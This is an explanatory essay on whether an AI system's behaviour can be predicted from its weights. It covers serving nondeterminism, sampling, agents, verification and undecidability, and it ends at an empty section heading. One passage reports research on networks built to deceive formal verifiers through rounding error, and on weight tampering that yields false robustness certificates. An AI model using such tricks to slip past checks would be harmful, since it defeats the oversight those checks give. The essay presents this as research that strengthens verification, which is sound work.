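# Whether a neural network's behaviour can be predicted from its weights

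## The claim that a network's behaviour follows from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Programmers choose the form of the computation, but they do not write the rules by which such a model answers a question. An automatic procedure uses examples to set the numbers in the computation, called weights. The finished weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. The weights and the form of the computation together define the function exactly, so it seems that anyone with the file has everything needed to work out how the network will behave.

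The question matters to evaluators, meaning anyone at a developer, an auditing firm or a government office who must judge what an AI system will do. Evaluators mostly run the system on test inputs and look at the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. If evaluators could reason from a complete description of the network, they would have a firmer basis for their judgements than any number of tests could provide.

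### Weights, training and the forward pass

The basic unit of the computation is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture consists of the number of layers, the connections and the fixed functions in between.

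For the plainest kind of network, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give a formula that fits on one line. With two layers of neurons between input and output it reads

M(x) = W⁽³⁾ φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ),

where x is the list of input numbers, each W is a table of weights and φ is the fixed function, applied to every number separately. Many networks also add a constant to each sum, and these constants count among the weights. One computation from x through to the output is a forward pass. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, has further kinds of step, notably an "attention" mechanism that determines which parts of the input bear most on one another, but a forward pass through a transformer is still arithmetic with fixed weights.

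Training sets a network's weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers don't know in advance which values would be good, so they start with random ones. The network then predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times.

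Neural networks vary greatly in size. The researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fitted the training and running of a small language model into 200 lines of Python and remarked that "Everything else is just efficiency". According to The Daily Compress' summary, *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 personal names. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Only 104 billion of them take part in any one step, because every layer but one contains 896 blocks of weights, or "experts", and the network's own arithmetic selects 16 of them in each. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and anyone may download it. Anyone may also download the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*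 (2026).

### From numbers to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with numbers. The forward pass then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the score of token i. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The standard procedure repeats this about 500 times to produce a 500-token answer.

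Karpathy's model has 4,192 weights and a vocabulary of 27 tokens, made up of the letters of the alphabet and a marker for the boundary of a name. Before training, its average error score is about 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27, which is the score for treating all 27 tokens as equally likely. After 1,000 steps of training on names, the score is about 2.37. The probability the model gives to the correct next token has risen only from roughly 4% to roughly 9% (a geometric average).

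### A network with six weights

For the question of what follows from weights, an even smaller network is more useful, and one can write it by hand. This was once the normal way to make a network: McCulloch and Pitts, as *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) recalls, set every connection of their small networks themselves so that the networks would compute logical functions. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons and one output:

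f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x2 - x1).

The first neuron has the weights 1 and -1, the second has -1 and 1, and the output adds their results with the weights 1 and 1. The complete list of weights is 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the first neuron computes 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes 0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

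Those few steps are both a forward pass and a proof. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that the record of a network's computation on an input x is a formal proof that f(x) = y, which is always available but typically not illuminating. This proof covers only one input, whereas an evaluator is concerned with behaviour over a whole range of inputs, such as f never exceeding 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

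The statement is true. One neuron gives zero and the other gives the larger input minus the smaller, so f(x1, x2) = |x1 - x2|, which is at most 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The six weights and the architecture entail this bound, but it can't be read directly off the list 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, 1, and no single forward pass establishes it. Running the network on every pair of inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 would take 10,201 passes and still leave out the points in between.

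The amount by which the list of weights changes is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes. Doubling the neurons' four weights and halving the two output weights changes every number in the file but leaves the function the same. Changing only the last weight, from 1 to 3, leaves the output unchanged whenever x1 is at least as large as x2, so f(0.7, 0.2) is still 0.5, but f(0, 1) becomes 3. An evaluator whose tests all happened to have the larger number first would miss this change.

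### The argument and its two versions

The thought that the weights settle the matter can now be set out as an argument:

1. The weights, the architecture and the input fix the network's output.
2. The evaluator has the weights (and the architecture, without which they are a bare list).
3. Whoever knows some facts can know what those facts entail.
4. So the evaluator can know whether the system will behave safely.

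Premise 2 is true of Kimi K3 but false of many other models, because some developers keep the file private and let outsiders use the model only through an interface. A law or a contract could change that access. The philosophical problems are in the rest of the argument, where several terms change between the premises and the conclusion. Premise 1 is about an output, while the conclusion is about behaviour. Premise 1 also concerns a network, whereas people use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. "Safely" also has no numerical definition, unlike "never exceeds 1".

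One can accept a modest version of this claim without accepting a strong one. The modest version is that the weights and the architecture settle the answer to every exactly stated question about the function, whether or not anybody ever works it out. The strong version is that an evaluator who has the weights can, for that reason, come to know that the system will behave safely. Premise 1 is enough for the modest version. The strong version also needs premise 3, where "can" means what actual evaluators are able to do, and it needs the steps from output to behaviour and from network to system.

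For the six-weight network, two lines of algebra are enough to get from the modest version of the claim to the strong one. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵² different inputs of only ten tokens, and the model accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. The number of possible inputs doesn't make the modest version less plausible, but people disagree about whether the strong version still holds.

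### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

The modest version of the claim is nearly uncontroversial. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on the release of weights, uses it as a definition, describing weights as the numerical parameters "that define a model's behaviour". Cochran (2025), in *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks*, argues that once the structure and parameters are specified, behaviour on any given input is fully determined and thus decidable. The qualification "on any given input" matters because a forward pass determines the output for one input and does not by itself answer questions about all inputs at once.

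Wegner (2025) goes furthest in *The 'Black Box'*, a published conversation with ChatGPT. He holds that a function is whatever its definition makes it, so there is no black box and no "lack of understanding of any form". This resembles the strong version but differs from it, because Wegner also maintains that training could equally well have arrived at quite different weights, and that we can therefore learn nothing from the internal operations. An evaluator who agreed with him would have a perfectly defined network but no way to learn from its internals whether it was safe. The doubled and halved weights above lend his second point some support, since they show that different weight files can define the same function. But they do not show that a given file is uninformative, because one can derive the bound of 1 from either list.

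Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, states the modest version more carefully in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasts neural networks with the objects of physics. A physicist's equations may fail to match the physical object, but a network consists of mathematics and code, so it and its training are "in principle fully specified". The limit on prediction is then how intelligible the system is. Nguyen finds this limit severe in practice, because networks have millions or trillions of parameters and deeply nested nonlinear functions, and the data is messy. Methods exist for proving that a network meets a stated constraint, but he considers them either hard to scale to modern architectures or limited to settings where someone can define correctness precisely.

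In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) rejects the strong version outright, for future engineers as well as today's. He argues that a theory of a large network would be "a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts" about connection weights, and that the only way to predict the network's behaviour on an input would be to run it on that input. He compares the network to a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it works in those 120 cases. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a short theory of how it works, which lets us prove that it multiplies any pair correctly. Worden holds that without such a theory there can be no valid safety case (a reasoned argument that a device is safe enough to use).

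The comparison is instructive partly because it is not exact. Someone who held the whole table could settle the matter by checking every row with a calculator, however tedious that would be, but a file of weights has no row for each input. Worden also overstates his case when he writes that there is no deductive way to prove a general property of a neural network across a set of inputs. The bound on f is such a property, and the proof is short. His reason is that an arbitrarily small change in the input might change the output completely, yet if both inputs to f move by at most d, the output moves by at most 2d. His claim is still a serious one for large networks that process text, where the smallest possible change is to swap one token for another, but it needs evidence about those networks and does not follow from what a neural network is.

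Philosophers have asked what sort of obstacle this is. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle, but cannot in practice because they have too many weights and connections, from systems that are opaque even in principle. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes some of the difficulty to the structure of the learning process rather than to a lack of access or human cognitive limits, and concludes that part of it may be irreducible. That conclusion concerns how training produces the weights, so an evaluator who already has the trained weights might not need to know how they were produced.

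Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs, so far mainly for networks with random weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra could read the printed weights of small networks and identify what they had been trained to do. Ahmed (2026) observes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that, if this holds up, one could look for hidden capabilities without designing test inputs, which is very nearly what the strong version of the claim implies. Ahmed also points out, however, that for the networks that played games, the prompt labelled what each input channel stood for, such as obstacles or reward targets.

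The early results are mixed. Ahmed gave a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, the weights of an image classifier after changing the order of its output labels. Claude correctly found which outputs belonged together, but named them in the order used by a well-known public dataset, so every class pair it interpreted was wrong. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) relays a result from the original report on a trait closer to safety: sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify which of two language models was sycophantic from the weights alone. It succeeded once it could see the models' attention patterns on its own prompts, but those patterns exist only when somebody runs the network. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to compute a small network's outputs from its weights, and attributes the difficulty to combining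 many steps: "The bottleneck is not access to weights but algorithmic composition." If that diagnosis is right, premise 2 can be fully true while premise 3 fails for a reader who has every weight.

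## How much of a deployed system's behaviour the weights fix

According to premise 1, the weights, the architecture and the input fix the network's output. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, states the usual form of this view: a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. This is true if "output" means the numbers that the formula yields in exact arithmetic. The weights, the architecture and the input don't fully determine the numbers that a particular computer obtains, the text that software builds from those numbers, or what an agent then does. This is why people who ask a chatbot the same question twice can, and usually do, get two different answers.

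### Rounding and the order of addition

The formula for a network uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits plus a power that gives the scale. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Neither answer is exact, and which one the computer returns depends on the order in which it adds the numbers.

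Real formats keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example 0.1 + 10²⁰ - 10²⁰, which comes to 0 from left to right and to 0.1 if the computer does the subtraction first. In another of its examples, adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders gives 102 different totals. A neuron in a large language model may add thousands of products, and the weight file does not specify the order.

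The order of addition doesn't matter in the six-weight network f, because each of its sums has only two terms, though rounding can still change its output. Tripling the neurons' four weights and dividing the output weights by three leaves the ideal function unchanged, just as doubling and halving did. But a computer that keeps three significant digits stores 1/3 as 0.333 and gets f(1, 0) = 0.999 instead of 1. Two weight files can therefore define the same ideal function but different floating-point functions.

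### Why a busy server can give a different answer

A server that runs a language model for many users collects their requests into a batch and puts them through the network together, which makes better use of the chip. One user's answer can then depend on how busy the server is:

1. The number of requests at that moment determines the size of the batch.
2. The software divides the work among the chip's many cores according to that size. In a large batch, one core can add up a whole sum for one request while other cores handle other requests. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum into parts, gives each part to a different core and then combines the results.
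3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the scores for the next token come out slightly different.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which of them is ahead.
5. The chosen token joins the text, and the network computes every later token from a different input.

The five steps apply even without random selection. At a "temperature" of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

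Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on which of the chip's parallel cores finishes first. The unpredictable order in which cores finish therefore doesn't normally explain why answers vary, as was commonly thought. A chip that repeats one large multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits every time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers. But users can't control each other's requests, which affect the answer even though no information passes between conversations.

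To measure the effect, the lab ran the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". In 1,000 runs of 1,000 tokens each, it got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. The lab then substituted routines that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one routine.

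### Reproducible serving since 2025

That slowdown has since shrunk enough that speed is now a weak reason for running evaluations that nobody can repeat. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the new routines within weeks (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025) and cut the slowdown from about 62% to about 34% (*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, 2026). *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a reproducible answer forced its whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text quickly, checking it afterwards and redoing whatever differs from the reference computation. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches, and reports 15 to 324% more throughput than with the batch-invariant routines. In November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues,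 2026) reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal for two mid-sized models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into serving software.

Reproducibility under one kind of variation does not guarantee it under others. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another widely used serving program. They varied the batch, the way the server cut up a long prompt, and its reuse of stored intermediate results. A comparison failed if any bit of the scores differed, which need not change the answer. With the model Llama3.1-8B, most configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 cases when the server cut the prompt into pieces of different sizes. The team's own program matched in all 5,488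 comparisons. It also has a machine-checked proof, though the proof relies on assumptions about such things as the compiler.

Hardware is another source of variation. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared a Mac with an RB3, a small robotics board, using the same model files, prompts and seeds. The two machines had similar overall scores but gave different answers to some questions. In three repeats of 20 of these questions per model, each machine gave consistent answers and every disagreement recurred. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied a much broader collection of 87,840 models and found that switching to another manufacturer's chips changed the results of only 0.2% of the models for AMD and 0.4% for Intel.

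Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an ordinary server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, or 2.5%. That is usually acceptable to an evaluator who wants an average score. But it makes predictions about a particular request less reliable, as well as claims that something will never happen.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

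A mathematical proof about a network usually concerns the ideal function, computed without rounding, so it may not hold for the deployed network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted the guarantees of a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, because it had not modelled rounding accurately. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that even a verifier that accounts for rounding and correctly bounds the exact output can fail to bound the deployed network's output. They also built networks whose deployed behaviour differed arbitrarily from the behaviour the verifiers had examined, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

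These networks were designed to deceive, and the danger for ordinary ones seems much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a formally verified program that certifies that no small change to an image will alter a network's classification of it. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 (the distance between the two images' lists of pixel values). The usual tests of these networks allow changes of 0.14 to 0.3, and he found no false certificates for the test images at that size. When he let an adversary alter the weights, false certificates appeared at the usual sizes too, for 24 of 9,549 certified images in one network and for 7.9% in another. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals. Murray's certifier allows for rounding and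 rejects all of these false certificates. An evaluator who receives a weight file from somebody else has good reason to insist on a guarantee that accounts for rounding.

For some networks the gap disappears. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a network in 32-bit arithmetic computes exactly what the ideal network does, whatever the order of addition. Roughly, the inputs and weights must be whole multiples of simple binary fractions such as 1/256, and the sizes of the terms in each sum, counted in that sum's units, must total at most 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). Then no partial sum needs rounding. The six-weight network meets the condition for inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/256, because the sizes of the terms in each of its sums total at most 512 units.

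This does not carry over easily to language models. A language model wrote the networks in *Spec2Weights* with simple weights that ordinary training does not produce. The guarantee also does not hold in the 16-bit formats that many language models use. One of the networks measures distances in a maze correctly for up to 1.39 million steps in 32-bit arithmetic, but goes wrong from step 684 in a 16-bit format.

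### From scores to text

Even with exact scores, the weights would give only probabilities, which the system's operator can adjust. For the three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 before applying softmax raises the first probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the third from 0.09 to 0.02. Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and excludes the rest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, the third token could never appear. So changing one setting can determine whether a system ever produces a particular token, even when the weights stay the same.

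The random draw is only a partial obstacle to prediction. Software usually makes the draw with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can repeat it. Even without the seed, the scores and settings determine how often each answer will come up, which is often what an evaluator wants to know.

Faults in this layer can change what a system does while the weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so a few users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai characters. A separate fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. *Fundamental Determinism of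 Neural Networks and Security* (2025) would class any such variability as a defect, because networks should be deterministic "under fixed inputs, weights, and execution conditions". This is a sensible engineering standard, but it makes determinism depend on the execution conditions as well as the inputs and weights.

### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is a language model that software calls repeatedly to carry out a task, with tools such as a web browser. As *Phronix* (2026) describes it, the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the next input. The model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software, or scaffold, also controls which instructions, notes and earlier results go back into the input. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes an agent's choice of action as a function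 of two policies, the model's and the scaffold's, and the weights define only the model's.

Changes to the scaffold made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, work less well in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights. First, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Second, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Third, the company had added an instruction to be brief to the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before the user's own. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

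An agent's own actions also affect its later inputs. An agent that searches for one phrase will read different pages from an agent that searches for another, and a mistaken note that it saves to memory today may be in its input next week. The six-weight network can show how this affects prediction if each output becomes the next x1 and the outside world supplies x2. Starting from (0.7, 0.2), the first output is 0.5. If the world then supplies 0.5, the second output is 0, and if it supplies 0, the second output is 0.5. The weights don't determine which of these will happen, but they do guarantee that no output will exceed 1 as long as x2 stays between 0 and 1. If the world supplied 5 at the second step, the output would be 4.5.

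A property that holds for every input in a range therefore carries over from the network to the system if someone can guarantee that the system's inputs stay within that range. For a real agent, the range has to include whatever may turn up on a web page, in an e-mail or in a message from another agent. Harm may also depend on more than the output, since the same command to delete files can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related objection to inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers. The inference requires behaviour to stay the same even though the inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing all differ, which the paper calls a strong and unsubstantiated assumption.

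### What an evaluator can fix or record

A defender of premise 1 can reply that all of this is just more data, which a careful evaluator can fix in advance or write down. That is true of much of it. For example, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) lists its experiments' prompts, model identifiers, number formats, serving software, selection settings and seeds, and its results can be recomputed from logs of every turn. The reply works less well for the parts of the world that the evaluator doesn't control.

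| What the outcome depends on | Can the evaluator fix it beforehand? | Can a log capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, number format, software version, hardware | Yes, with control of the servers | Yes |
| Order of addition | Yes, with reproducible serving software | Rarely in full |
| Selection settings and seed | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt, scaffold, stored memory at the start | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and files in a sealed test environment | Yes | Yes |
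| Live websites and outside services | No | Only what they return |
| Users | No | Only what they write or do in the system |
| Other agents | Only if the evaluator runs them too | Otherwise only their messages |

Even complete logs have limits. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chronological log obscures which action depended on which earlier result, and converts such logs into graphs of these dependencies. A log also doesn't show what would have happened under different conditions. *MemGym* (2026) replays the recorded actions of coding agents in a copy of their original environment, but only up to the point where a different way of managing memory would first take effect. After that the agent has to run live, because the log has results only for the actions the original agent took. An evaluator who must decide before release whether a system is safe has no log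 of its future use.

Qin and colleagues offer a good model for a corrected premise. Their definition of deterministic inference holds constant the weights, the number formats, every feature of the platform that affects the values, the prompt and the starting state of the random selection. Two runs that agree in all of these must produce the same scores and tokens, bit for bit, as far as both runs go. Ordinary servers fail this test because the load also affects their values, so the order of operations has to go into the premise as well. Premise 1 should then read:

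1. The weights, the architecture, the number format and the exact order of operations, together with the input, the selection settings and the seed, fix the text that a network produces. In an agent they fix each proposed step, given the input that the scaffold has assembled so far, but they do not fix what the world sends back.

In this form the premise is true, but premise 2 now requires more. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 has its weights and architecture, but not the serving software, system prompt or tools of every company that uses it. Nobody has the future inputs of an agent that will work among strangers. The evaluator must either show something about the agent's behaviour on every input in some range or estimate which inputs are likely.

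## What "predictable in principle" can mean

An evaluator may have to show something about an agent's behaviour on every input in some range, and may be told that the weights make this possible "in principle". That phrase can mean at least six things. The first three in this table ignore all limits on time, memory and skill, and the last three restore some of them.

| The answer is | What this requires |
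|---|---|
| Fixed | The known facts leave only one possible answer |
| Computable | For any given input, a mechanical procedure finds the output in finitely many steps |
| Decidable | For a question about all inputs, one mechanical procedure always ends with the right answer, for every system of a stated kind |
| Feasible | Somebody can get the answer with the time and memory that actually exist |
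| Cheaper than running | Getting the answer takes less work than running the system |
| Graspable | A person can follow the reasons why the answer is right |

Small examples can mislead because they tend to pass every test of predictability at once. The bound of 1 on the six-weight network f is fixed, and anyone can prove it in two lines and see why it holds. Subtracting one input from the other and dropping any minus sign also gives any single output with less arithmetic than running both neurons.

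For larger systems, the six meanings are no longer equivalent. Each of the other five implies that the answer is fixed, because an answer must be fixed before anyone can compute, decide or understand it. Feasibility also implies that some finite procedure produces the answer. Few other implications hold. Being able to compute any single output does not provide a method for answering questions about all of them, and a method that is certain to finish may need more time than the universe has left. Whether a prediction is feasible is also independent of whether it takes less computation than running the system. One forward pass through Kimi K3 is feasible without any shortcut, while a computation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps remains infeasible even if a shortcut halves it.

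An answer can be feasible to compute without being graspable, since nobody can follow billions of multiplications. It can also be graspable but infeasible to compute, because there may be a short proof that nobody can find. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of looking for a proof by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, a search that is certain to end, but only long after the stars have burnt out.

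### Answers that exist but that nobody has

Worden's multiplication program, which looks up every product in a table of unknown origin, does well on most of these tests. Its outputs are fixed and computable, and anyone who has the table can check row by row whether it is correct. But the program only looks up products, so predicting its output takes no less computation than running it, and the table doesn't explain why its entries are what they are.

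Aaronson describes a much larger table. Suppose two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before the first is convinced that the second is conscious. A table could then list every possible history of their conversation and what the second person would do next in each case. Because the table is finite, the second person's side of the conversation is computable, even though the table would not fit into the observable universe. Computability is therefore a very weak condition for anything of limited size.

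His prime number example shows that an answer can be computable without being known. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ - 1, which has about 13 million digits. Let p′ be the next prime. This description picks out exactly one number, and a simple program is guaranteed to find it, since there is always a prime between N and 2N. But nobody would say that describing p′ this way broke the record for the largest known prime.

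Aaronson suggests that the difference is one of efficiency. An algorithm can write out the digits of 2ᵏ - 1 in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but he knew of no similarly efficient algorithm that provably finds the next prime. The difficulty is that the gap before the next prime might be enormous. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees only that the gap is below a limit that itself grows exponentially with the number of digits. If somebody proved a stronger conjecture, on which the gaps are always short, p′ would count as known by Aaronson's criterion, although the number itself would be the same as before. (The next section takes up what such criteria imply about knowledge.)

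"The worst answer this model can give" resembles p′. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the software always takes the most probable token and cuts every answer off at some length, each prompt has exactly one answer. Every exactly stated question about those answers is then decidable, because an evaluator could settle it by going through the list. But Aaronson mentions a cosmological estimate that no observable process can involve more than about 10¹²² bits. Even a list with one bit per prompt, marking its answer as safe or unsafe, would exceed this by a factor of 10⁴⁸⁷⁸.

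### Questions without a general method

Going through a list works only if the list is finite, and agents can in theory read and write without limit. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general method for systems that can run arbitrary programs. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its code such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

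*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reproduces the standard proof, which is short. Here is a version for the property of ever printing the word "delete":

1. Suppose that a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "delete".
2. Take any program P and any input w. Write a new program Q that runs P on w without showing P's output and, if P finishes, prints "delete".
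3. Q prints "delete" exactly when P finishes on w.
4. So the checker could tell whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so there is no such checker.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI. The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it does not show that a particular system cannot be verified. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly cautions against reading the theorem as a result about any particular function. A single yes-or-no question about a single system is always decidable in a trivial sense, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. An evaluator may also use a method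 that sometimes answers "don't know", or accept only systems built to be easy to check.

The theorem also requires systems that are Turing-complete, meaning that between them they can carry out every possible computation on inputs of any length. Many papers claim this for transformers. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs let the context window (the text the network can read at once) or the precision of the numbers grow with input length, which amounts to using a different network for each length. A real model has a fixed window and fixed precision, so by itself it is a finite function. What the whole system can compute depends on how software manages text that doesn't fit in the window.

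Cui and colleagues prove that if the software keeps replacing old text with a summary, a fixed transformer needs only a constant amount of memory however long the input is. It cannot even recognise palindromes of unlimited length. If the software instead drops the first token of the text and adds the new token at the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input. With unlimited external memory, the system can be Turing-complete. Combining these results with textbook facts about such machines gives a different answer for each arrangement:

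| What the software does with long text | Is there a general method to tell whether the system stops on a given input? | Is there one to tell whether any input at all leads to a given result? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises it | Yes | Yes |
| Drops one token, adds one | Yes | No |
| Reads and writes memory without limit | No | No |

The middle row shows that an evaluator can have a complete method for each single input and still have no general method for all of them. Whether a general method exists can also depend on the number format. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether there is any input that a given transformer accepts. For the idealised transformers common in theoretical work, the question is undecidable. With fixed-width arithmetic it becomes decidable, but in some cases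 any method's worst-case running time grows exponentially.

The last row can apply to ordinary networks. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used an automated search to find a system prompt that made a publicly available model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, correctly follow all 1,857 rules of a simple system at temperature 0. At each step, a rule reads the first two symbols of a text and adds one or two symbols to the end, and then the first symbol is dropped. This system is known to be able to run any program, so the model can carry out any computation if it has an unlimited text as its memory. Networks with random weights could do the same with a suitable trained encoding of the symbols, so we can't infer anything about what a network has learned from its Turing-completeness. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers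 and Agents* (2026) finds that transformers with finite precision are not Turing-complete, but that agents built from them with memory and execution modules are.

Understanding how a network works does not always make its behaviour predictable either. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that turns the description of a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) into a network that imitates it, with no training. Every weight has a known purpose. For example, one neuron computes "x1 and x2" as ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) when both inputs are 0 or 1. Someone could use this method to build a network that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and stops if it finds one. The builder would understand every weight but still not know whether the network ever stops.

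Every computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking no deployed system is Turing-complete. A machine with one gigabyte of memory must stop or start repeating itself within 2^(8 billion) steps if it receives no new input. Questions about its behaviour are therefore decidable, but they are no easier to answer. Aaronson complains that the distinction between finite and infinite is "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about", and this is true for evaluators too. Their usual obstacle is that getting an answer is infeasible, and Rice's theorem neither creates nor explains that obstacle.

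### Irreducibility and weak emergence

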